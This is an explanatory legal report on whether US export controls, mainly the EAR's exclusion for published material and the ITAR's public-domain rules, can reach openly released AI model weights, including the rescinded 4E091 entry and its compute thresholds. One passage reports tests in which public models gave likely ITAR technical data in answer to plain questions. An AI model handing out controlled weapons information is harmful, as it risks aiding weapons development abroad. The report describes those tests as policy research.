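# Can export control law reach AI model weights after they are publicly released?

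## What do export controls regulate, and where do released weights fit in?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical information may leave a country or reach foreigners inside it. The United States first applied them to arms sales, extended them to commercial goods during the Second World War, and kept permanent controls on commercial exports afterwards, as Cremean recounts in *AI Export Controls* (2025). Controls on artificial intelligence have mainly covered hardware. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train and run large models.

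Export controls are poorly suited to open-weight models. The developer posts the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, where anyone can download them. There is no shipment to inspect and no named customer, and copies may be on computers in dozens of countries before an official looks into the release.

### What someone who downloads the weights has

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the civilian export rules, explained model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It described an AI model as a program that applies a series of mathematical operations to whatever the user enters. The model's architecture is the design of those operations. Developers write the architecture into code, but before training the program's output is largely meaningless. Training runs large quantities of data through the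 program while an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights, which determine how heavily the result of each operation counts. BIS treated the trained weights as the valuable part. Outsiders can often find the architecture in public documents or reverse-engineer it, whereas training new weights for a leading model takes a large cluster of advanced chips.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and architecture has a working copy. Running it takes standard software and enough computing power, but nothing more from the developer, not even an account or a connection to its servers. Users of a closed model instead send requests over the internet through an interface (an API), while the weights stay with the developer. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein draws this contrast in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw two of its closed models worldwide within hours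 of a Commerce Department letter in June 2026 because users had no copies of the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot disable copies that others have downloaded. Deleting its own copy, asking websites to take the file down, or changing the terms on which it offers the model does not alter those files. Every copy works as well as the original, and nobody has a full record of who holds one. A developer could add a permission check to the accompanying code, but anyone with the code can remove it. Users also fine-tune weights (train them a little further on new data), which produces a new file that a search for exact matches of the original would miss.

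### The three American regimes

Three bodies of US law could bear on such a file.

| Rules | Statute | Agency | Object of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) | Commerce Department, through BIS | Civilian and dual-use items; the sensitive ones appear on the Commerce Control List |
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | State Department, through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Weapons, military services and related technical data on the US Munitions List |
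| Sanctions regulations | Chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Treasury Department, through its Office of Foreign Assets Control | Dealings with sanctioned countries, companies and people |

"Dual-use" items have both civilian uses and military, terrorist, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses. A general-purpose language model easily fits that description, so most of the argument about weights concerns the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items.

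The EAR and the ITAR both start with the item being exported, and the EAR does not cover items under the State Department's exclusive control. Sanctions, as Cremean notes, start with the parties to the deal. Under sanctions, the same software can be lawful to send to one customer and unlawful to send to another, regardless of what it does. An exporter may therefore have to comply with the Treasury's sanctions as well as the Commerce Department's export controls.

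### Subject to the EAR, with or without a licence

The EAR govern "items", a term that covers physical commodities, software and technology. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, even an ordinary pencil, is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies.

An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence, and BIS warns readers not to confuse the two. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. Some exports that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead under a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Whether a licence is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it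 an "is informed" letter.

For the "what" part of that test, exporters look for an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code of an entry on the Commerce Control List. In the code 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers, the E stands for technology (a D would mean software), and the last three digits identify the entry. BIS created this entry in January 2025 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered any value a model learned in training that used 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, and it applied to every destination. BIS never enforced the rule behind the entry and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 (BIS, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

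An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list is called EAR99. Most EAR99 exports need no licence, but one may be required if the destination is embargoed, the recipient is blacklisted or the use is forbidden. Weights that a US company keeps on its own servers are EAR99 if no list entry describes them.

Publicly released weights generally are not, because the EAR exclude technology and software that someone has published. The gap between EAR99 and full exclusion looks technical, but a good deal turns on it. If an item is subject to the EAR and merely unlisted, BIS can add a licence requirement by writing a new entry or sending a letter. If the item is outside the EAR, the ordinary licence requirements have nothing to attach to until BIS changes the exclusion itself. (Separate rules, on Americans who assist weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence, regulate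 the person's activity instead.)

### Exports that never cross a border

In its basic sense, "export" in the EAR means shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States by any method. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", which the EAR also cover.

Sharing controlled technology or source code within the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export." If a company in California shows either to an engineer who is a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, even though nothing has left the United States. Under the EAR, that country is the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR are stricter and count every country where the engineer has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Giving technology or software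 to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export.

The EAR calls this kind of disclosure a "release". It means letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or exchanging such material with a foreign person in speech or writing. The term is narrower than the everyday "release" of a model, and a conversation between two colleagues can be enough. Putting weights online for everyone is better called "public release".

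Source code is a program as people write it. A compiler turns it into object code, the instructions that a processor runs. Deemed exports cover source code but not object code, presumably because a person can learn much more about how a program works from the source code than from the object code.

Weights fit neither description well, because nobody writes them line by line and no compiler produces them. They are values that a program reads while it runs. They also do not fit well within BIS's general definition of software as a collection of programs, where a program is a sequence of instructions. When BIS listed weights, it put them under technology, which the EAR define as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item.

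Rozenshtein points out that when users can reach a model only through an API, a control on its weights would not cover them, because they never receive the weights. But it would cover the developer's employees who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

### Four acts that a law might target

People who ask whether the law can "control open weights" often mean different acts. There are at least four, and this report refers to them throughout by the numbers below.

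1. First posting: the developer uploads the weights to a site open to the public.
2. Continued offering: a host, such as the model repository Hugging Face, keeps the file available and serves it to each new visitor.
3. Copying by third parties: people who already have the file mirror it, share it directly with one another, or post a fine-tuned version.
4. Possession or use: someone keeps the weights on a machine, or runs them.

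Act 1 is the easiest for a regulator to target, because one known company does it at one moment and may hold the only copy until then. Act 2 involves few parties, many of them large businesses with legal staff and known addresses. Both acts look like exports in the ordinary sense once someone abroad downloads the file. Under a special definition in the EAR, making encryption software available on a website that people overseas can reach is itself an export, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers.

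Export controls are harder to apply to Act 3. A student in Ohio who passes the file to another American in Texas has not exported it. Sending a copy from Germany to Brazil could be a reexport, but only if the weights are still subject to the EAR, and someone would have to detect the transfer before the rules could be enforced.

Act 4 barely fits the concept of an export, because a person who runs a model on a home computer transmits nothing. The EAR do regulate a change of end user or end use within a foreign country, so they can still apply to an item after it arrives there. A general ban on Americans keeping or running a file would be closer to a contraband law than to an export control, and its supporters would have to find authority for it outside the definition of "export".

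An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so a copy of the weights is not exempt just because it is abroad. Released weights fall outside the EAR because officials wrote an exclusion for published material.

### How courts test laws that burden speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution also protects publishing, so a rule against Act 1 or Act 2 could face a challenge that a rule about chips would not. Three terms from First Amendment law recur in the disputes over encryption, gun files and weights.

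A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens, such as an injunction against a newspaper article or a requirement to get a licence before publishing. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech because of its content. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it as well.

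Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that regulate speech without regard to its content, or that burden it only as a side effect of regulating conduct. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law may not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Governments win under this test much more often than under strict scrutiny.

"Prior restraint" refers to the form a restriction takes, and the two kinds of scrutiny determine how strong a justification a court will require from the government. A licence requirement for posting weights could raise both issues, but only if posting a file of numbers counts as speech. Whether computer code counts as speech has been disputed since the 1990s.

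### Current rules, lawful rules and effective rules

Three claims about released weights are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that export controls do not cover the weights, that export controls could not cover them, and that covering them would be pointless.

Whether export controls cover released weights today depends on the text of the regulations, especially the exclusion for published material. The answer can change whenever an agency amends that text.

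The statutes and the Constitution determine how far the government could lawfully change the text of the regulations. In the opening section of Part 734, BIS describes how far the regulations exercise the government's legal authority but expressly leaves the limits of that authority undefined. The published exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and for certain files used to make guns, so other wording is possible. It is harder to say whether a similar exception for weights would survive in court.

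The practical effect of a control depends mostly on its timing and on which act it targets. A licence requirement for first posting might keep a future model's weights on its developer's servers, but even if every court upheld it, it would not affect copies of earlier models that people had already downloaded.

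## Do publicly released weights count as published under the EAR?

Publicly released weights ordinarily count as "published". The EAR no longer cover them once the developer posts them on a site open to everyone, under terms that let people pass them on. Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes published information and software from the EAR, and section 734.7 defines "published". BIS applied that definition to weights in January 2025, when it created entry 4E091. The doubtful cases are releases with conditions attached and releases that the developer never agreed to.

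### What the definition requires

Part 734, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, excludes six kinds of information and software: published material, the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses, patent information, non-proprietary system descriptions and certain telemetry data. The fundamental research exclusion could cover a university's model before its release, because it applies to work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. A company that keeps its weights secret until release has to rely on the exclusion for published material.

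The government's online edition of its regulations gives the definition in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. As the text stood in August 2026, it had four elements:

- the material is technology or software;
- it is unclassified;
- it "has been made available to the public";
- it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

When the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the current definition in 2016, the explanation it published in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) tied the word "unclassified" to the executive order on classified national security information. Being dangerous or kept secret by a company does not make weights classified. A model built for an intelligence agency might be classified, but a commercial model normally is not.

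For public availability, the definition gives examples:

- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on internet sites available to the public;
- submission to journal editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that the material will become public if accepted.

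The words "such as" introduce the list, so other routes can qualify too. Weights on an open repository fit the internet example directly.

The definition does not require the site to be well known or the file to stay up for any minimum time. When BIS proposed the wording in 2015, one commenter called internet posting a loophole for those reasons, another warned of deliberate abuse, and a third pointed out that a person could apparently take technology out of the EAR by publishing it. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR.

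The first public posting takes the weights out of the EAR without any decision by BIS. But if a developer uploads its weights to a private folder on a foreign server a week before launch, it exports unpublished weights. Few exports of EAR99 weights need a licence, but if BIS had put the weights on the Commerce Control List, the early upload could be a violation even though the launch was not.

The example about submissions could help a developer that shares weights with researchers before release. It covers computer-readable datasets, algorithms and other representations of knowledge, which is broad enough to include a file of weights. But it applies only if the developer intends the material to become public if it is accepted for publication or presentation, so a confidential preview for business customers would not qualify.

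Offering a model to the public through an API does not publish its weights. Publishing one model's weights also does not publish those of related models, such as a larger model that the developer withholds. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the new weights private, those weights are unpublished, even though anyone can download the original model.

### Whether weights are technology or software

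BIS listed weights as technology in 2025, although they fit the EAR's definitions of technology and software awkwardly. The classification makes no difference for published weights, because section 734.7 covers both technology and software. The result would be the same if weights were neither, because under a note to section 734.3(b)(3), information outside the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR, apart from the separate rules on foreign boycotts.

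| If weights are | Weights the developer keeps private | Weights the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Subject to the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Software | Subject to the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Information that is neither | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

BIS evidently rejected the last row, since it listed weights as technology. Besides technology and software, the only kind of item under the EAR is a physical commodity. The exclusion for published material does not cover commodities, so a hard drive full of published weights is still subject to the EAR as a hard drive.

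The definition's exceptions for encryption software and gun files do not describe the weights of a general-purpose model.

### Licences with conditions

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and pass on the material, usually on condition that they keep the copyright and licence notices. Weights on a public site with such a licence count as published under the text of the EAR, because a notice requirement does not limit who may receive a copy.

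Other developers release weights under what they call a community licence, which lets anyone download them but limits what people may do with them. Section 734.7 mentions only restrictions on dissemination. A licence might forbid weapons work, or require very large companies to negotiate separate terms, and still leave everyone free to obtain and share the weights. Such limits on use should not stop the weights from counting as published, and neither should a requirement to include a copy of the licence when sharing them.

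A licence that lets anyone download the weights but forbids them to redistribute the file is a harder case because, read literally, it restricts further dissemination. But in its 2016 explanation, BIS wrote that the relevant restrictions do not include copyright protections or generic property rights in the physical medium. This must be right for ordinary publications, since a novel in a bookshop is published even though its buyers may not print and sell copies. If the licence only withholds permission that copyright law already lets the developer withhold, it arguably adds no relevant restriction.

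The older definition of "published" covered material that was generally accessible to the interested public, and BIS described the new wording as simpler in structure but the same in scope. A file that anyone can download from the developer's page plainly met the older test, which suggests that it also meets the new one.

However, BIS mentioned copyright and property rights but not contracts. A developer that makes people promise not to share a file before they download it is using the same kind of agreement that companies use to keep information confidential. Copyright also may not protect weights, because a training algorithm, not a human author, sets the numbers. If it doesn't, only the contract prohibits sharing. And internet posting is given as an example of "unlimited distribution", so it is not obvious that putting weights on a public web page overrides every restriction in the terms.

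The stronger argument is probably that weights count as published even if their licence bans redistribution, because anyone can still download them from the developer. That argument is weaker if the licence also excludes people in named countries, since the terms then deny the weights to part of the public even if the website serves everyone. Neither section 734.7 nor the 2016 explanation deals with model licences.

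A developer in doubt can look at the frequently asked questions on BIS's website, which give practical examples of publicly available technology and software. BIS describes the examples as illustrative and not comprehensive. The developer can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under section 734.3(d) nobody may rely on it as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

For now, whether released weights count as published makes little difference for most destinations. Weights that fail the test are still subject to the EAR, but as EAR99 items they can go to most countries without a licence. However, a public download page cannot restrict downloads to those countries, so if the weights are legally unpublished, a download from an embargoed country could be an unlicensed export. If BIS later added weights of that kind to the Commerce Control List, the new entry would cover them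 without any change to section 734.7.

### Downloads after an approved request

Some developers require people to apply before they can download weights. The nearest example in the definition of "published" is a subscription, which must be available "without restriction to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase" the information. Information can therefore count as published even if people must pay for it, and requiring them to fill in a form should not change that. If everyone who gives a name and an email address receives a link, this is much like a free subscription.

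Weights probably remain subject to the EAR if the developer chooses who gets them, and the developer then has to check destinations and recipients in the usual way. A company that sends its weights only to university researchers, for example, has not made them available to everyone who wants them. If it also makes the researchers promise not to share the file, the weights fail the requirement of unrestricted dissemination as well.

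An access form that approves almost everyone but rejects applicants from a few countries or on a sanctions list falls between these arrangements. Read strictly, the subscription example excludes weights released this way, because some individuals who want the file cannot have it. Under a looser reading, the weights would fit the example if the interested public in general can get them. The wording does not settle which reading is correct. Screening out embargoed countries is a sensible precaution if the weights are subject to the EAR, but it may also be what keeps them subject to the EAR.

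### Leaks and thefts

If an employee or an intruder copies a company's secret weights, the copying alone does not publish them. BIS assumed this in its January 2025 rule, which named thieves among the few people able to use a "closed-weight" model, one whose weights are not publicly available. A thief who then sends the file abroad is exporting unpublished weights. Whether that export needs a licence depends on the same questions as any other export. For EAR99 weights it often would not, and prosecutors would have more use for trade secret and computer crime laws.

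Section 734.7 does not settle whether stolen weights count as published once the thief posts them on a public site. Its test is whether someone has made the material available, and it does not specify who or mention permission. A commenter on the 2015 proposal noted that the definition did not seem to address posting by someone other than the rightful owner. BIS agreed, added that other laws and regulations address such cases, and left the definition as it was.

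That reply supports two readings. On the first, leaked weights are published like any others, and "other laws" means the laws under which the thief can be punished. The wording fits this reading better because it does not require consent, and BIS did not add that requirement when it had the chance. This reading is also much easier to apply, because a person who finds a file on a public site often cannot tell who first put it there.

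On the other reading, leaked weights are not available without restrictions, because the owner never lifted the restrictions and a thief cannot. Trade secret law may still forbid people who know about the theft from sharing the file. BIS's statement about copyright and generic property rights does not clearly refute this argument, because a duty of confidence is not a copyright or a generic property right.

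The first reading is more likely to prevail for people who download a leaked file in good faith, but BIS's 2016 answer does not settle the point. Even on that reading, if the thief needed a licence to send the weights to a foreign server, publishing them a day later would not make that transfer lawful.

### How BIS applied the definition in January 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set the threshold for 4E091 at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Note 1 to the entry excluded published weights "in accordance with § 734.7". BIS thus accepted that weights can be published, and it excluded them under the general definition of "published".

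To apply the threshold, a developer had to count operations across all of a model's training, including later fine-tuning. BIS illustrated the count with a simple layer of a neural network. Each weight takes about six operations for each piece of training data: two to calculate the output and four to work out how the weight should change. For a model with *N* weights and *D* pieces of data, the total is

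operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Take a model with 1 trillion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its total is 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is over the threshold. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a little over a third of it. (The formula is a good approximation for models that use all their weights on every token; many recent models use only some of them.)

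BIS also tried to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by training a model on another model's output. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model.

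Suppose a new model was trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, largely on private text generated by a closed model whose own training took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The combined total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the new model's weights would have been over the threshold. If the older model's weights had been published, its training would not have counted, and the new model would probably have stayed well below the threshold.

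### Closed models behind the best published one

Publishing one model could also remove closed models from the entry's coverage. Under Note 2, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a moving benchmark, here called *M*. *M* was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by a combination of widely used tests. *M* was based on the most efficient published training methods, so it could differ from the number the published model's developer had used.

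In effect, the control on closed weights began at 10<sup>26</sup> operations or at *M*, whichever was higher. If *M* was 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, Note 2 had no effect, because the entry already started at 10<sup>26</sup>. If someone then published a stronger model that raised *M* to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would drop out of the entry, while one trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> would stay in. BIS specified that *M* should not fall as training methods improved, so that a model that had dropped out would not come back under control. A company could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to classify it.

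BIS reasoned that no one would divert a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger one for free. The note did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the American threshold by posting a sufficiently capable model. Someone who stole and leaked such a model could have done the same, if leaked weights count as published.

### Fine-tuned versions of published models

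A private fine-tune of an open-weight model is unpublished, and 4E091 counted the operations used in the original training as well as those used in the fine-tuning. Without a special rule, the entry could have covered a small company that did only a little extra training on a very large public model. BIS wanted people to be able to adapt open models for beneficial uses, so Note 1 also excluded models derived from published ones, up to a limit on the additional training.

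The regulatory text set the limit at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of *M*, whichever was higher. BIS's introductory explanation gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead, apparently by mistake, but only the regulatory text has legal force. The percentage mattered only for published models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, where 25% of *M* is more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The examples below assume that the company kept its new weights private and that the original model's training took exactly *M* operations.

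| *M*, and original training | Additional training | Total | Limit on additional training | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |

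The company that added 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have needed a licence for its weights only under the lower of BIS's figures, the one in the explanation, which would have set its limit at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company that added 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> could have taken its own version out of the entry by publishing it.

### Why BIS left open weights out

BIS gave both factual and policy reasons. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because developers of open models had used less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better training methods, which they kept secret.

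BIS also thought that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the safety of the models and work on defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products, such as translation applications, that the leading AI developers lacked the expertise to make. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for risks and develop ways to reduce them.

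For support, BIS cited *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report from another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). It cited the report alongside its statement that its "general practice" was not to require licences for exporting open weights. BIS had never listed any weights before, so it presumably meant its practice with published material in general. It cited the report again for the government's intention to monitor the risks of open weights and consider what to do if they grew. It did not cite the report for any limit on its power to control open weights.

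This explanation fits poorly with Note 1. BIS presented the exclusion as a judgement about the models that existed at the time, which it might revise, but the note had no upper limit on computing power and no test of danger. If a developer had published a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the entry would not have covered the weights, however dangerous BIS thought them. To control them, BIS would have had to rewrite the note and also deal with section 734.7, which already put published weights outside the EAR.

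This gave developers a strange incentive to publish their weights. An American developer of a model above the threshold would generally have needed a licence to send the weights to one Indian company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The developer could have posted the same weights online for anyone in the world, including that company, without a licence. The commenter who observed, in response to the 2015 proposal, that publishing could take technology out of the EAR had described the same problem in general terms. Companies that spend heavily on training have commercial reasons not to give their weights away, which may be why BIS accepted the gap.

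### The end of 4E091

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, and in practice they never had to. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

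The announcement did not amend the regulation, so the entry for weights remained there for another year and a half. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty during that period about which parts of the rule still applied. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, when it published a new rule mainly about remote access to advanced chips.

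The rescission left two hardware measures in place, according to Morrison Foerster: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision on chips made abroad with American technology. The firm confirms that BIS removed 4E091, which it calls the classification for AI model weights, and mentions no replacement. Its list of the rule's main changes includes no change to the definition of "published".

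With 4E091 gone, the unpublished weights of a general-purpose model are EAR99 unless they match another entry. The weights of a specialised model might match one. For example, the list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", and BIS could argue that weights trained for that purpose embody such technology. This would matter mostly to developers that keep their weights private, because section 734.7 applies to published technology whichever entry describes it, apart from the exceptions for encryption and guns.

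## When would weights fall under the arms rules, and does posting them take them out?

Weights fall under the ITAR when they are closely tied to something on the US Munitions List, such as a missile. The EAR's exclusion for published material does not cover them then, because the State Department has jurisdiction. The ITAR has its own exclusion for information in the "public domain" (which here does not refer to expired copyright), but it is narrower. It does not mention the internet, and in 2015 the State Department said that nobody may put controlled information into the public domain without government approval. This mostly does not affect developers of general-purpose models, because their weights normally stay under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction.

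### How weights could become technical data

The ITAR control "defense articles", meaning the items on the Munitions List and their technical data. As of August 2026, the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* includes information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article, and software "directly related" to one.

Weights fit the ITAR's definition of software more easily than the EAR's. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* gives an open-ended list of what software includes, with algorithms and logic flow as well as programs. Even if an official decided that weights were not software, they could still be technical data, as information required to operate a weapon.

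Suppose a contractor trains a network to pick out tanks in the infrared images from a guided missile's camera. The missile is on the Munitions List, and it cannot find its target without the weights. The weights are therefore technical data, and the contractor needs a licence or an exemption to send them to a colleague in Germany or show them to a German engineer in Texas. This is true however much computing power the training took, and even if the contractor started from an open-weight model. The law firm Hinckley Allen (2023) found that the Munitions List did not contain the term "artificial intelligence", but noted that the list could still cover defense articles that incorporate AI, such as drones that fly in swarms.

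Training data can cause the same result. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* argues that weights may be controlled if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled system. For example, a company might fine-tune an open-weight language model on controlled repair manuals for a fighter engine so that mechanics can ask it questions. If the model can recite the procedures in the manuals, its weights contain information required to repair a defense article. If it learned only how technical manuals are usually worded, the case for control is much weaker. The company would have to test what the model can reproduce, because it could not tell which had happened by looking at the weights.

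A model can also produce controlled information that its developer never deliberately gave it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading US developers. The testers used plain questions and no tricks, and every model produced likely ITAR technical data in at least one category of defense article. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

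The ability to produce technical data probably does not make a model's weights technical data under the ITAR. If it did, the ITAR would already cover many leading models. A model can work out an answer that appears nowhere in its training data, much as an engineer can, and the ITAR do not treat the engineer as technical data. But Just Security found no authoritative guidance from either department even on outputs, and it did not cover open-weight models.

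### Why general-purpose models are different

If a company trains a language model on public text and sells it to banks and hospitals, the weights do not come under the ITAR just because an air force later buys the model to summarise maintenance reports. The intended use after export is not, by itself, a factor in whether the ITAR cover an item. For the same reason, the missile contractor's network would stay controlled even if the buyer wanted it for wildlife surveys.

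Many entries on the Munitions List cover an item only if it is "specially designed", a test with two steps. The first step covers software whose development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled function, as well as any software for use in or with a defense article. The second step excludes some of that software, including software developed for general purposes or for both listed and unlisted products. A developer relying on either of those exclusions needs documents from the time of development, such as contracts or marketing plans, that show what it intended.

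The company with the banks and hospitals should have plenty of such documents. A contractor that fine-tunes the same model to choose targets for a military drone would not, so the ITAR could cover the contractor's version but not the original.

The government's handling of Anthropic fits this division. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the June 2026 letter about the Mythos and Fable models came from the Commerce Department. The government did not use the arms rules, even though these were powerful models.

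The State Department might list a later model. The ITAR allow it to designate an article that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage" and to put it in a miscellaneous category of the Munitions List until there is a proper entry. The State Department (2025) described the list's purpose in similar terms when it revised the list in August 2025. That test concerns what an item can do, so a general-purpose model could meet it in the future.

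### The eight routes into the public domain

Information in the public domain is not technical data. Section 120.34 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Public domain*, requires such information to be published and generally accessible to the public through one of eight routes.

| Route in section 120.34 | Would it cover weights? |
|---|---|
| 1. Sales at newsstands and bookstores | Only if a shop sold copies |
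| 2. Subscriptions open to any individual without restriction | Perhaps, if a download account open to everyone is a subscription |
| 3. Second-class mailing privileges, a postal rate for periodicals | No, for a download |
| 4. Libraries open to the public, or from which the public can obtain documents | Perhaps, if an online repository is a library and a weights file is a document |
| 5. Patents available at any patent office | Rarely; a patent might describe the training method but would not normally include the weights |
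| 6. Unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show in the United States that is generally accessible to the public | Yes, for copies handed out there |
| 7. Public release in any form, after approval by the responsible government department or agency | Yes, including on the internet |
| 8. Fundamental research at accredited US universities and colleges | Possibly, for a university's model; not for a company's own |

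University research does not qualify for the last route if the researchers accept other restrictions on publishing their results, or if the US government funds the work and controls access to the results.

The EAR's list of examples is open-ended and includes public internet sites, whereas the list in section 120.34 of the ITAR is closed and does not mention the internet. Some compliance offices count websites anyway. For example, the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists websites without access controls among the ways to qualify. This is sensible for an article that has been online for years, but it is not in the text of the regulation.

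The other difference is that publishing under the EAR's general definition doesn't require government approval. Under the ITAR, the only route that clearly fits an ordinary download page is the seventh, which requires approval first.

*Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an exporter send approved data abroad without a licence even before anyone has published it. This exemption is the only one in its list that applies to countries under a US arms embargo.

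Some weights might not be able to enter the public domain at all. Section 120.34 refers to "information", but a few Munitions List entries name software as a controlled item in its own right. One covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyses the electromagnetic spectrum, which could include a network trained to identify enemy radars from intercepted signals. The State Department could argue that such weights are a listed item, like a radar receiver, and not information that can enter the public domain.

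The State Department took a similar position on encryption in the 1990s. FindLaw's *United States Export Controls And The Internet* reports that the department regarded encryption code on the Munitions List as controlled even if it was already available online, a view that Philip Karn challenged in court. The argument for control after publication is weaker for software that is only "directly related" to a weapon, because the ITAR treat that software as technical data, and the definition of technical data excludes information in the public domain.

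The wording about intelligence software is officially temporary. The State Department first added it in 2015 because exporters might have read the previous version as excluding some intelligence-analysis programs. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended it to 30 August 2028, when the word "software" is due to be removed from the entry, though the department says the ITAR covered these programs all along.

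Public-domain status also does not cover everything a developer might do with the weights. Helping a foreign person develop or use a defense article is a "defense service", which needs its own approval. The department's industry advisers complained that some advisory opinions suggested instruction could be a defense service even if it used only public-domain data (DTAG, 2012). A developer that posts a model publicly may therefore need permission to help a foreign army fit the model into a missile.

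### Does publishing need permission?

Only the seventh route expressly requires approval. One natural reading is that people may publish by the first six without approval, since there would be little reason to state the requirement only for the seventh if it applied to all of them.

On the government's reading, weights are still technical data just before publication, so releasing them to foreigners is an export that needs a licence. Section 120.34 covers information that "is published", so on this view it describes material that has already been lawfully published and does not authorise anyone to publish it. Its weakness is that it makes the exclusion nearly useless to the first publisher, the person most likely to need it.

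The constitutional objection dates back to at least the 1970s. In 1977, a National Security Agency employee warned a professional engineering society that discussing cryptography at international conferences might violate the ITAR. The president's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department about the rules. In a May 1978 opinion, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed.

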